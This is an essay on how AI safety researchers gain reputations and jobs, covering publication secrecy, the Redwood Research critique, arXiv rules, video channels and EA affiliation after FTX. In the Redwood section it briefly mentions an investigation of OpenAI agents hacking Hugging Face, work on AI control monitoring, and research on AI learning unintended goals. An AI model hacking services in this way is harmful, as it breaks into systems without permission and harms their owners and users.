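Lightcone Commons could provide better evidence, since several evaluators may rank the same project. Before each round, the organisers could ask evaluators which applicants' posts they had read. Researchers could then compare how readers and non-readers ranked the same applicant, which would control for differences in ability between applicants. Evaluators would already have chosen to read people whose ideas they liked, so the organisers would also need to assign evaluators some posts at random. If the posts raised an applicant's rank, the later results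 of funded projects would help show whether evaluators had learned something useful or merely enjoyed the writing.

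## What happens to researchers who cannot write in public?

Habryka could read Whittlestone's blog because she was free to keep one. Many people in AI safety can't write publicly, or find it much harder than their colleagues do. When two people are equally able but only one can show their work, an evaluator will tend to rate that one higher. This legibility bias can affect even an honest evaluator who reads everything available.

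In an invented example, 100 people apply for a research job. All are free to publish, and 30 of them are strong.

| | Strong | Not strong | Share strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good public work | 18 | 7 | 72% |
| No public work | 12 | 63 | 16% |
| All applicants | 30 | 70 | 30% |

Another applicant also has no public work, but comes from a company that forbids publication. If people from that company are about as able as the others, the right estimate is 30%, because the empty record reflects only the ban. An evaluator who doesn't know about the ban will use the second row and estimate 16%. A sentence about the ban in the application could prevent this mistake.

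But the evaluator's estimate for the applicant would still be 30%, compared with 72% for an equally strong person with a good paper. The estimates differ because the evaluator knows less about the first applicant, not because they made a mistake, and only some other kind of evidence can close the gap.

### Rules that keep work private

AI companies have commercial reasons to hold back results. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, citing seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reported that researchers needed several approvals to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a passage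 about a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers related to generative AI.

Berkowitz, in *Shifting tides*, reports DeepMind's defence that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that deciding early what can be published saves researchers wasted effort. All four accounts rely on the same newspaper article, so they don't confirm one another. Early decisions would help researchers who want a public record, because those researchers could choose a different project. But someone who finishes an embargoed paper in January and applies for another job in March has no public paper to send with the application.

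Other limits are informal. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, who work at a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, describe Anthropic staff who don't say all they think about safety research because they don't want to seem to undercut the company. Shlegeris thought this gave outsiders a badly distorted picture of what the staff believe, though Greenblatt added that it depended on the person and the audience. If they are right, a researcher with independent opinions may look to outsiders like someone who repeats the company's line.

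Civil servants often face stricter rules. Britain's Civil Service Code forbids them to disclose official information without authority, and the duty continues after they leave. Someone who spends three years assessing AI models for a ministry may write excellent reports that no later employer can read. They can describe the job on a CV, but a screener can't tell from the description how well they did it.

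Some safety researchers keep results private because they worry about information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm. In its *2018 update* (2018), MIRI announced that most of its results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. It was trying to clear up basic confusions about alignment and couldn't predict whether the answers would also help people build more powerful AI.

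MIRI explained the problem with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic bounds the rounding errors in a calculation but doesn't make computers faster, so a similar discovery would be safe to publish. Probability theory was central to developing neural networks that can classify pictures, though it can't classify a picture by itself. MIRI didn't know which of the two its own discoveries would resemble.

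MIRI's staff also reported that the policy helped their research, because they could think more freely in private when they didn't have to ask whether each idea was safe to share. The institute expected substantial drawbacks. It would have fewer chances to try out possible recruits, and donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support. It did not list the effect on researchers who later left with no public work to show.

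MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed that the policy covered its research overall. According to a critique by Omega, the anonymous team that Manifund consulted, MIRI eventually said that its research directions had failed. Anyone who had worked on them in private would have had no success to point to and no published account of what went wrong. In 2024 MIRI turned towards policy and outreach. One reader of its *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* welcomed the change but wondered whether staff hired for technical work had the right skills.

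Conjecture, a London alignment company founded in 2021, also kept secrets from its own staff. Employees might not know the details of a colleague's project, or even that it existed, and only the chief executive had access to everything. Such a policy can also limit a researcher's references, because colleagues may be unable to judge the researcher's work. Conjecture published the policy and encouraged other organisations to adopt something similar, but said that none had publicly committed to it.

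### Work that leaves little to read

Most of Greenblatt's early interpretability research never came out, though no rule stopped him from publishing it. He studied how very small language models choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He read a great deal of web text and found many small effects, such as extra attention to capitalised words, that he couldn't reduce to a clean explanation. Shlegeris told Greenblatt that he hadn't been known for interpretability at all, despite understanding language models better than most people in the area.

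Greenblatt accepted only that this had been true of small models. Praise from a colleague is also a reference and doesn't test the work. But other researchers could have used a report that small models were much messier than expected. Shlegeris now thinks Redwood should have acted more like biologists with their first microscope, looking at many things and reporting what they found.

Managers and operations staff often write little of interest to outsiders. A research manager's success appears in other people's papers, and good operations work may mean that nothing goes wrong. Outsiders hear about such work mainly when it fails. In 2023, for example, people publicly debated Redwood's management after rapid hiring had led to several rounds of layoffs.

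People who write English with difficulty can publish, but each post takes them more effort. Suppose two equally able researchers would each spend up to 100 hours on a report to get an interview. The report would take the fluent writer 40 hours and the other 120, so only the first will write it. Whether a researcher produces a report then depends on their English as well as their ability. AI translation could cut the second researcher's time, but readers may mistake the result for text that an AI composed.

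### The argument over Redwood Research

In 2023, Omega published a critique of Redwood, and one of its main complaints was that outsiders could see too little of Redwood's research. Redwood had started in 2021 and received just over $21 million, $20 million of it from Open Philanthropy. About a third of this went to Constellation, an office that Redwood ran for several safety organisations. By Omega's count, major machine-learning conferences had accepted only two of Redwood's papers. Many other results were available only on the Alignment Forum, and Redwood had never released a significant fraction of its work.

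Omega accepted that publicising results that were still changing quickly had little point, but said that new colleagues need something to read anyway. It estimated from experience that writing up takes perhaps 10% to 20% of a project's time. Redwood then had ten researchers, so writing up everything would have taken the equivalent of one or two of them, or $150,000 to $500,000 a year at the salaries Omega gave for junior and mid-level engineers. That is small beside Open Philanthropy's first grant of $10 million, though the 10% to 20% is Omega's impression and slow writers would need longer.

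Redwood could inform its main funder without publishing. One of Open Philanthropy's chief executives sat on Redwood's board, many of the funder's staff worked at Constellation, and Omega described personal relationships between people at the two organisations. Omega said these connections gave Open Philanthropy access to Redwood's plans and current thinking, but worried that they also made an unbiased evaluation harder. When Redwood received the first grant, it had little track record beyond its founders' reputations, and a new group without such connections would have found it much harder to get $10 million.

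Redwood's junior staff probably needed a public record more than its leaders did. The leaders could explain unpublished work to Open Philanthropy in person. Around ten people had left by then, and a former employee applying elsewhere couldn't count on the same chance to explain their work.

Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, replied that he shared many of Omega's concerns. He thought Redwood produced too little research and blamed this partly on its structure and management. Its biggest mistake, he wrote, had been trying to grow too quickly. But he thought causal scrubbing, a method for measuring how well an explanation accounts for a model's behaviour, mattered much more than the conference paper Omega had praised. Redwood had published causal scrubbing only as forum posts, and Omega thought a flagship project deserved at least the detail and rigour of an academic paper. Another commenter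 was surprised that Thomas's reply didn't address Redwood's poor communication with other machine-learning researchers or its conflicts of interest.

Others defended Redwood. One commenter thought it had published a normal amount for what it had discovered, and that publishing more without doing more research would only make the papers worse. An academic who had advised Redwood said Omega's method would make any ambitious research programme look bad, especially early on.

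The same academic also defended Shlegeris, whom Omega had described as having three years of software engineering experience and a limited background in machine-learning research. He considered Shlegeris a stronger researcher than most people with doctorates in machine learning, though weaker at running experiments. Some of Omega's members then revised their opinion. They had marked Shlegeris down because his credentials didn't show his ability, and one well-placed reference supplied some of the missing evidence. But the academic was an adviser to the organisation under criticism, so his reference was not neutral.

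Outsiders can now see much more of Redwood Research's work. Redwood runs a public blog and says AI companies have built on its paper about AI control, which proposed ways to monitor AI agents that might be trying to cause harm. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, selected the paper for a talk. Redwood's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* also highlights an August 2026 investigation with METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The investigation examined how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

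Omega's criticism may have encouraged this change, but Redwood had also moved away from interpretability after becoming pessimistic about its results there. Its leaders had another reason to publish the first paper on AI control, because at one point they planned to draw attention to it, dissolve Redwood and go to AI companies to put the ideas into practice.

### Private evidence and who can get it

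References work best for people who already know someone the evaluator trusts. An employee who is looking for a new job in secret can't easily ask their manager for a reference, and a colleague who signed the same confidentiality agreement can give only general praise. A well-known employer can serve as a partial reference, but a person who did equally difficult work at an obscure company doesn't have that advantage. In a discussion of Redwood, one researcher said he would notably prefer the skills of someone with four years at a leading AI company to those of a new PhD.

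Evaluators can also read documents in private. Omega suggested that Conjecture show its plans to a few trusted researchers if it couldn't publish them, and MIRI wanted to keep the option of sharing findings with selected groups. Private sharing suits organisations because they control their own research, but an employee who sends a company report to another employer may be breaking a contract. It is safer to write something new on a public subject, if the company allows it and the employee has time.

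Work tests are probably the best option for people with confidential jobs, because applicants produce new work instead of showing past work. They may be worse than blog posts for someone who writes English slowly, because a blog post has no time limit.

A trial period shows an employer the most about a researcher who cannot write in public. Omega called trials one of the more reliable ways for both sides to judge whether a job suits someone, but it had heard of trials at Redwood that lasted several months, including one that lasted four. Some people found the uncertainty stressful during their trials. Few people with a permanent job, children or an employer-sponsored visa can risk four months without knowing whether a job will follow.

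MIRI offered a shorter version in 2018, when it helped run workshops of four and a half days for computer scientists, partly to find recruits. Shlegeris, who then worked at MIRI, decided whom to invite, choosing people he judged, in MIRI's words, "probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar". Applicants didn't need a doctorate or research experience, so the workshops could help people with no publications. But they had to convince Shlegeris first, and anyone he underrated lost the chance to show their ability at a workshop.

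### Is it unfair to ask for proof?

An evaluator who sees no work has good reason to be cautious, because secrecy can hide poor research as well as dangerous research. Some of Omega's reviewers had seen unpublished work from Redwood. Omega thought this work was generally worse than what Redwood had published, and suspected that was partly why Redwood hadn't released it.

Without public results, reputations can also spread by word of mouth. Omega described a speaker at a training camp in Berkeley who said that only one person had a good research agenda, and that he sent all his ideas to Redwood. The speaker told participants that working there was the best thing they could aim for. This advice reminded Omega of how people had once recommended MIRI, largely because they trusted its staff. Students who choose a career on such advice would benefit from being able to check it.

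Publication lets other people test a claim. When Redwood applied causal scrubbing to various explanations of how neural networks work, the scores were unimpressive, and this shook its researchers' confidence in the field. Outsiders can't run such a check on an unpublished explanation. But the episode also shows why evaluators shouldn't trust a public record too much. Greenblatt felt that the literature had implied a deeper understanding than researchers had, though he allowed that he and his colleagues might have read the papers carelessly.

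Demanding many publications can also lead people to choose easier problems. In *leogao's shortform*, leogao argues that careers that depend on papers reward researchers who find a reliable, low-risk way to produce them, which makes major breakthroughs less likely. Greenblatt similarly thought that interpretability researchers often picked behaviour that was easy to explain. He had studied how a model chooses between "is" and "was" because that choice was very important for the model, and ended up with little he could publish.

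How much proof an evaluator should demand depends on the decision. In the invented pool of 100, an employer who rejected everyone without public work would lose 12 of the 30 strong applicants. Interviewing all 75 people without public work would find those 12, at a rate of about six interviews for each strong applicant. Among applicants whom a rule had prevented from publishing, it would take only about three. An employer with little time could therefore ask applicants whether anything had stopped them from publishing, check the answer, and first interview those who had been stopped. A 30% chance that someone is strong may justify an hour's interview, but a funder can reasonably insist on seeing the work, in private if necessary, before granting $10 million.

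## Is reputation moving from the forums to X, Substack, arXiv and podcasts?

Besides posting on the forums, researchers who are free to publish can comment on X (formerly Twitter), publish essays on the newsletter service Substack, or appear on podcasts and video channels. They can also post papers without peer review on arXiv, a free online archive. If employers and grantmakers now find people in these places, a high karma total matters less than it used to.

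### Have readers left the forums?

LessWrong has kept its audience. Many of its activity measures peaked in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT and a TIME article by Yudkowsky, and were lower in 2024. Lightcone reports that the number of users almost doubled in 2025 and page views rose by around 65%. It publishes these figures in its year-end appeals, so there are none yet for 2026.

The number of new posts on LessWrong seems steady. The site had 748 in November 2025, but 212 came from Inkhaven, a programme at Lightcone's campus where 41 writers each published a blog post every day for a month. The other 536 average about 18 a day, as do the 507 accepted posts that a user counted in February 2026, though the two counts may not follow the same rules.

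More traffic doesn't necessarily mean more readers for a newcomer. One participant in a discussion of the site's design said that most visits go to posts more than a year old.

The EA Forum's monthly users fell by 35% between November 2022 and November 2024. Sarah Cheng, then its interim head, wrote in *What are we doing about the EA Forum* (2025) that usage had fallen steadily since early 2023. *EA Forum update (June 2025)* reported that usage had been stable for months, and in *Moving on from the EA Forum* Cheng credited her team with halting the decline in 2025 while its staff fell from about five full-time jobs to two. There are no public usage figures after that. Readers commenting under *CEA is growing again*, a post from February 2026, asked CEA to resume maintaining its usage dashboard.

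The drop probably has little to do with Substack or X. FTX collapsed in November 2022 and the scandal brought a burst of readers, so a comparison that starts that month exaggerates the fall. Applications to the movement's main conferences also fell by 42% between 2022 and 2024, and people who had only moved their writing elsewhere would have had no reason to stop applying.

There is no comparable data series for AI safety writing on X, Substack, arXiv or podcasts, so nobody can compare their growth with that of the forums. But the EA Forum's staff have acted as if many of the people they want are elsewhere. They promote posts on Twitter, Reddit, Substack and Instagram, and have asked users to suggest interesting Substack and Twitter writers to invite. They also began copying their weekly digest to Substack. Cheng wrote that if the EA Forum, the EA subreddit and EA Twitter all started from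 nothing today, she wouldn't be confident that the Forum was the right one to build on.

Writing published elsewhere is also copied to the Forum. For example, the Forum's staff reposted an essay from Coefficient Giving's farm animal welfare newsletter, with a warning that its author might not see or answer comments.

These signs suggest that the field has added new channels without abandoning its forums. Redwood Research, for example, now has a blog and a podcast, and its leaders still argue with critics in forum comments.

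### How the channels differ

| Channel | Who selects | Feedback | Main readers | Evidence of quality | What a newcomer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, EA Forum | Moderators, then voters | Hours to days, often detailed | People in or near the field | Karma and comments | A post that passes screening and gets early votes |
| X | Ranking software and users who repost | Minutes, usually brief | Anyone | Who follows and replies | A repost by a well-known account |
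| Substack | Readers who subscribe | Hours to days | Subscribers | The author's past work | Recommendations or an existing audience |
| arXiv | An endorser, then moderators | Months, mostly as citations | Academic and company researchers | Fit with the subject area | An established author willing to endorse |
| Podcasts, video | A host or ranking software | Days, mostly as view counts | From specialists to the general public | The host's choice of guest | An invitation, or the skill to make videos |

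The entries for X and Substack describe how those services generally work, because nobody has studied how AI safety employers use them.

Detailed criticism is the forums' main advantage. In a survey of EA Forum users, one respondent thought other platforms such as Twitter would offer at most a tenth as many posts and comments that changed their views on important topics. Another shared a post, was urged by a reader to apply for a job, and got an offer. CEA used ChatGPT to reword these answers to keep them anonymous. People who dislike the Forum were unlikely to take the survey.

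Informal channels are easier to start on. A Forum user complained that the site's dry, academic tone made them feel pressure "to act like a robot" and readers often downvoted attempts at humour. Someone else replied that Twitter and Bluesky were the places for that. A newcomer who would spend weeks polishing a first forum post might write a useful reply to a researcher on X in five minutes. But the researcher's followers may scroll past it, and an employer would have trouble finding it later.

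### Getting onto arXiv

A paper on arXiv looks like ordinary academic work and reaches people who never visit the forums. The archive holds nearly three million papers, mostly in computing, physics and mathematics. It does not peer-review submissions, but getting a paper onto it has become harder.

A first-time author on arXiv needs an endorsement from an established author in the same field. Until January 2026, an email address at a reputable university or research institution was enough. arXiv ended that exemption on 21 January to reduce fraudulent submissions, according to an excerpt published by Library Learning Space (2026). People who have already posted in the same section don't need an endorsement.

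arXiv's guidance describes the process:

1. The newcomer looks up related papers on arXiv and follows a link that shows which of their authors may endorse. Endorsers must have written a set number of papers in the area, posted between three months and five years ago.
2. The newcomer sends one of them a draft and a six-character code. arXiv asks people not to write to large numbers of endorsers at once.
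3. The endorser checks that the paper belongs in the field and that its author knows the basics, then enters the code with a yes or a no. arXiv doesn't tell the newcomer which.
4. After a yes, the newcomer can submit the paper, and arXiv's moderators can still reject it or move it to another category.

An endorsement therefore doesn't mean that anyone has checked the results. Someone on a fellowship such as MATS can probably get one from a mentor the same day. A self-taught researcher has to persuade a stranger to give one, much as outsiders to the Alignment Forum once had to find a member willing to promote their posts.

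On 31 October 2025, arXiv's staff announced in *Attention Authors* that the computer science section would also require review articles and position papers to have been accepted by a journal or conference through peer review. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion, according to *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* from HKUST Library, a university library in Hong Kong. Authors must now supply proof of acceptance, and arXiv will probably reject papers without it, according to The Decoder.

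arXiv blamed a flood of submissions that AI tools had made quick and easy to write. It complained that many reviews were "little more than annotated bibliographies", in a passage quoted by 404 Media. In May 2026 it added a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output they haven't checked, with a right of appeal. The Next Web pointed out that this will catch careless people but not those who use AI to fabricate data or make false claims sound plausible.

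The rule on reviews and position papers affects AI safety more than most of computer science, because so much of the field's writing is argument about systems that don't exist yet. The doctoral student whose survey of 70 interpretability papers had such trouble at the Alignment Forum in 2021 could now post it in arXiv's computer science section only after a journal or conference accepted it. Someone who reruns a published experiment and reports new results needs only an endorser. A newcomer can still publish an argument on a forum the week they write it.

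### Papers or posts?

The anonymous team Omega argued in its critique of Redwood that safety researchers should write for the wider machine-learning community. That community is many times larger than the safety field and has knowledge the field needs, Omega wrote, but its members rarely read or cite the Alignment Forum. Omega said papers would bring independent criticism and experienced recruits. It also said staff at AI companies would be more likely to adopt a safety method they had come across in their own literature.

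One of Redwood's early projects shows how isolation can set back research. The team tried to train a language model never to continue a story with someone getting hurt. They used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make a model fail and then training the model on them. The result fell well short of the goal. Omega said this was unsurprising, since hundreds of researchers had spent nearly a decade on similar defences. On a standard image-recognition task, even models with the best defence known classified fewer than half the images correctly when an attacker altered the images in ways people could barely see. Omega thought Redwood could have saved considerable time and money by reviewing the literature more thoroughly and talking to specialists. This is a good reason to read papers and consult the people who write them, but a weaker reason to write one, because Redwood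 could have asked for advice without publishing anything.

Papers can also give unknown researchers the same standing as a rich organisation. Omega judged Redwood's best paper no more impressive than one written mainly by two independent researchers and another by two doctoral students. Omega admitted picking those two papers from the best work by academics and independent researchers, but these researchers needed neither a large budget nor friends at Open Philanthropy for an evaluator to rank them beside Redwood.

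One objection to papers, made by leogao, is that careers built on them reward safe, predictable projects. Omega itself listed others: outsiders may struggle to say anything useful about early-stage work, and MIRI had worried that engaging with them could make its research worse. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said that LessWrong had encouraged him to polish and post previously private dialogues, and had made discussion of AI safety more candid and less polished.

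Some influential work might never have become a paper. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, published *What Failure Looks Like*, one of his best-known essays, only on the Alignment Forum, although he had his own blog. Alex Zhu wrote a forum guide to Christiano's research plans, which a journal would have had little reason to publish because it explained someone else's ideas. Yudkowsky responded to it, and Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, called it a major reason he eventually worked on those plans.

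Much of the disagreement goes away when the same work appears in both places. Hubinger and his colleagues released *Risks from Learned Optimization* in 2019 as a paper and as a series of forum posts. It is about AI systems that learn, through training, to pursue goals other than those they were trained for. Rohin Shah said it had brought the problem much more attention by making the case for it in far more detail than anyone had before. Releasing it in both forms let academics cite it and forum readers post objections.

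The complaint that papers are slow applies mainly to peer review, since an author with an endorser can post experimental results on arXiv soon after finishing them. The 2025 rule brings the delay back for position papers, the kind most like forum posts. Nobody has compared what happens to similar work published as forum posts and as papers. Omega gave no citation counts for its claim about who reads the Alignment Forum, but the claim is plausible, especially for researchers with no other connection to AI safety.

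### Reputations made elsewhere

*AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how advanced AI might arrive, came out on its own website in April 2025. The site had about 5 million unique users that year, compared with 4.2 million for all of LessWrong. Visitors viewed about two pages each on average, as expected for a single long document, while LessWrong visitors viewed more than five. The American vice president read the scenario, and two YouTube videos about it had roughly 9 million and 4 million views.

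The people behind *AI 2027* were already well known on the forums. The AI Futures Project wrote the scenario with help from the blogger Scott Alexander. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's researchers, had published *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* on LessWrong in 2021, a post about what AI developers could do with a trillion times more computing power. The founder of AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, wrote in a review that the post's ideas were the best available way to forecast when advanced AI would arrive. Lightcone designed the website, and Habryka claimed about 30% of the credit for the scenario's impact, though he thought its predicted dates were too early. A record on the forums came before fame outside them, but that doesn't show the fame depended on it.

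Robert Miles is a better example of someone who built his reputation outside the forums. He has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. In 2025 two EA Forum writers who were comparing video channels asked around 50 people which AI safety creators they watched or liked best. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of his videos. One of the writers found this surprising because other channels had far more views. A rival creator suggested that Miles came first because he started earlier and, unlike most of the others, shows his face.

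Institutions tied to the forums still played a part in his career. The Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers included the head of LessWrong, gave him about $300,000 over three years. The managers could judge him by his videos, as Habryka judged other applicants by their posts.

People may also encounter the same idea through several channels. A video creator described first hearing about *AI 2027* in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, then reading the full text, and later watching two videos about it. He said each added something. But an employer would find it hard to tell which of them made Kokotajlo's reputation.

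### What can view counts measure?

The two writers who asked about Miles also produced the most detailed public comparison of AI safety videos. They wanted to know how much useful attention each channel gained per dollar. In outline, a channel's score is

$$\frac{\text{views}\times\text{length}\times\text{share watched}\times Q_a\times Q_f\times Q_m}{\text{cost}}.$$

$Q_a$ is the importance of the audience, where a random person counts as 1. $Q_f$ is how much a minute of the video conveys compared with an average minute of Miles's videos. $Q_m$ measures, from −1 to 1, how well the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear. The cost includes the creator's time at a market salary and is net of advertising and sponsorship revenue.

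Good channels scored between 150 and 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. The writers estimate that paying YouTube to promote an existing video buys about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar, as does a Super Bowl advertisement. These results helped make the case for more spending. Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, put the return at about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar when it announced *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, a paid three-month programme for 20 people.

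The scores depend heavily on opinion. A 12-minute video that cost $5,000 and had 100,000 views gets 80 minutes of viewing per dollar if people watch a third of it on average. With a fidelity score of 0.5 and a message score of 1, the adjusted figure is 160 if the audience score is 4 and 480 if it is 12. The writers gave an audience score of 4 to Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers, and 12 to Miles.

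The data were also unreliable. Where creators hadn't supplied figures, the writers assumed that people watched 33% of a video, but one creator said his most popular podcasts averaged 12%. He also said they had underestimated the viewing time of his short clips by a factor of about ten. They had put his costs at $24,000, including unpaid work, but he had worked only four weeks on his grant, at $2,000 a week. With his own numbers, his score rose from 18 to 389. The writers defended counting unpaid time, arguing that a creator who works for nothing at first will eventually need a salary. They invited others to change the quality scores in their spreadsheet.

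Minutes watched may be the wrong measure. The same creator pointed to a video by a small channel, Siliconversations, that urged viewers to email their political representatives about AI. It had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, a rate of at least 2.5%. A polished video made with the same campaign group had 1.4 million views but, he said, led to far fewer emails. Others thought the hundredth minute someone watches matters much less than the first.

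None of this measures reputation directly. Someone can watch a video to the end and send the email without learning whether the video's maker would be good at research. The informal survey about Miles came closer, and its results did not match the view counts. Researchers could learn more by asking hiring managers which creators they had heard of and whether they would interview them.

The comparison got some scrutiny in forum comments, where creators corrected the data and readers proposed other formulas. Nobody had done this in response to YouTube view counts.

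### Followers instead of karma

AI safety does reach a wider audience outside the forums. One commenter put engagement on the EA Forum at about 240 hours a day in 2025, across all its subjects. The two evaluators estimate that people have spent about 31.6 million minutes watching Miles's videos, or about 144 hours a day over ten years. On these figures, his videos alone have averaged more than half the Forum's daily hours.

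Miles's videos also cost less per hour. The commenter estimated that CEA spent about $6.17 on the Forum per hour of engagement, while the videos cost about $1.90 an hour if the evaluators' guess of $1 million in total is right. The real gap may be larger, because the Forum figure leaves out its writers' unpaid time. But an hour of watching a video and an hour of arguing with other researchers are not equally useful to someone seeking a research job. Another user thought the Forum was worth much more than it cost, because he guessed that 500 hours on it had raised the value of his work by at least 20%.

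Readers lose a measure of specialist opinion when reputation moves off the forums. The Alignment Forum shows a score that comes only from members. A subscriber count weighs an experienced interpretability researcher and a curious teenager equally, and both may have subscribed for entertainment. An employer could look at which researchers follow or reply to someone, but this takes more work than reading a total and again favours people whom those researchers already know.

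People can also buy an audience openly by advertising, as some podcasts do for their episodes. One creator suggested comparing likes with views as a rough way to spot this. He said an episode with 20,000 views and only 50 likes has 20 to 40 times fewer likes than he would expect from viewers who found it by themselves. Advertising isn't dishonest, but employers can learn little about ability from a view count that rises with the advertising budget.

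Attention on these channels also brings in money, which karma does not. A creator who makes long videos reported earning about $4 per thousand views on a ten-minute video and $7 on a 40-minute one. At those rates, a technical explanation with 5,000 views brings in $20 to $35, and a dramatic story with a million views brings in $4,000 to $7,000. Karma also favours subjects on which everyone has an opinion, but on these channels choosing such a subject can earn a creator enough extra money to cover rent.

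Few creators in the comparison could live on income from advertising or subscriptions. The Cognitive Revolution, an AI podcast with sponsors, had revenue of about $500,000 over two years and estimated costs of $750,000, including its host's time. Most of the other channels depended on donations. Channels that earn enough from advertisers or subscribers can criticise a grantmaker without risking their income, but they have to keep their audience happy.

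## Has being known as an effective altruist or rationalist become a career risk since FTX?

Someone who posts on the EA Forum under their own name builds a reputation for their work, but also publicly links themselves to effective altruism. That link became awkward in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the movement's most famous supporter and said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, according to AFP's *Effective Altruism*. A jury convicted him of fraud for stealing billions of dollars from customers, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The movement lost a huge donor and much of its good reputation. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes steady growth until 2022, serious damage from the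 collapse and several difficult years before a recent recovery.

### What the public noticed

Few Americans thought worse of effective altruism after FTX, because few had heard of it. Rethink Priorities has measured awareness of it several times. It first asks people which terms on a list they recognise. This exaggerates awareness, since 8% say they have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers invented. It then asks people who say they understand effective altruism to explain it. They pass a looser check if they hint at its main ideas, and a stricter one if they clearly describe an idea or name a person or scandal connected with it.

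| US adults surveyed | Say they have heard of EA | Pass the looser check | Pass the stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 (before the collapse) | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| July to September 2024 | 12% | 2% | under 1% |
| February to April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | about 1% or less |

*How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes the first survey, which had 6,130 respondents. The last two had 4,890 and about 5,600. The fall in the last column may not be real, because the researchers suspected that even 2.6% was too high. But the figures rule out a large rise in awareness after the scandal.

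Surveys without such checks can mislead. YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2023 and reported that 22% were familiar with effective altruism and that 81% of those approved of it. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023) calls the 22% figure exceptionally unlikely to be true.

In 2025, between 65% and 70% of people who really knew the movement viewed it positively and between 20% and 28% negatively, depending on how strictly their knowledge of it was checked. A year earlier, *Pulse 2024* had found 51% positive and 38% negative among those who passed the stricter check. These percentages come from very few people. If 1% of 4,890 respondents passed, that is about 49 people, and the margin of error on the 51% is roughly plus or minus 14 points. Rethink Priorities found no reliable change between the two years.

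Among respondents who passed the stricter check, those who had also heard of FTX rated effective altruism lower than those who hadn't, averaging 4.4 against 5.6. The scandal probably explains part of this gap. But people who follow financial news may also differ in other ways that affect their opinion of effective altruism, and the survey can't separate these effects.

Few students mentioned the scandal either. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) combines several surveys, including one of university students between November 2022 and February 2023. Of the 233 students who had come across effective altruism, 13 mentioned FTX or its founder when asked what the term meant or where they had heard it. One reader objected that these questions would miss students who had lowered their opinion of the movement but didn't think to say so. Asking students directly about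 their concerns would have been a better test.

The damage was much greater inside the movement. In December 2022, members rated their satisfaction with it at about 7.5 out of 10, down by 0.5 to 1 point. Of the 951 people who gave scores for both before and after the collapse, 43% had become less satisfied and 4% had become more satisfied. Over 30% said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders.

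### Employers outside the movement

No comparable survey covers employers. A reader of the 2023 summary asked whether anyone planned to study people who knew effective altruism but weren't part of it, such as machine-learning researchers, academics at leading universities and technology workers around San Francisco. The reader suspected that these groups' opinion of it had fallen much further than the public's. Someone who helped compile the summary knew of no such plans. They had heard that people working in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX, and found this plausible, but guessed that effective altruists in policy also overestimate how much outsiders care.

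Job-seekers therefore have to rely on advice. In 2024 the organiser of a university effective altruism group asked EA Forum users whether to list the role on a CV when applying for ordinary jobs. Most who replied said yes. One thought employers would see running a charity-minded society as a sign of character and energy. Another expected employers to value it about as much as organising a sports team or a charity week, and thought how the applicant talked about it in an interview mattered more.

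A third commenter said an employer who looked up the movement would get a good impression. Someone else tried the search and found the movement's own website, Wikipedia and a BBC article about Bankman-Fried. The main dissenter, posting from a throwaway account, claimed to work in American policy and advised leaving the role off applications for most jobs in that field. Another user complained that nobody could check this and that the writer could have given reasons while staying anonymous.

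The surveys suggest that being known as an effective altruist is little risk in most jobs. If 1% of people who screen CVs know what effective altruism is, and 20% to 28% of those dislike it, two or three screeners in a thousand would hold it against an applicant. Awareness is higher among men, people aged 25 to 45, high earners and graduates of elite universities, so it may be much higher in some workplaces. If 10% of screeners knew what effective altruism was, 20 to 28 in a thousand would dislike it and about 65 to 70 would like it.

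These answers come from people who chose to spend time on the EA Forum, and none of them reported applying for jobs both with and without the role listed. Researchers could test the effect by sending employers matched CVs, half listing an effective altruism society and half a general charity society. They would need about 900 applications of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a drop in the interview rate from 20% to 15%. The result would apply only to the industries they tested, since an affiliation that doesn't matter to a bank could still hurt an applicant to a Senate office.

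### How affiliation became a political weapon

People in politics have openly used ties to effective altruism against others. An early target was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the institute. Critics said this network would push the risk of an AI catastrophe to the top of lawmakers' agenda at the expense of other concerns. Fellows could thus become part of a political story because of who paid their salaries.

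By 2025, an old speech to effective altruists could draw public criticism. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* was about Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND. In 2017 he had told an effective altruism conference that the movement's supporters could do a lot of good in government, even in fairly junior positions. Fox News quoted an unnamed former Defense Department official who described the speech as a plan to "infiltrate" think tanks and government. RAND replied that Matheny wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service and believed that good policy needed a wide range of views.

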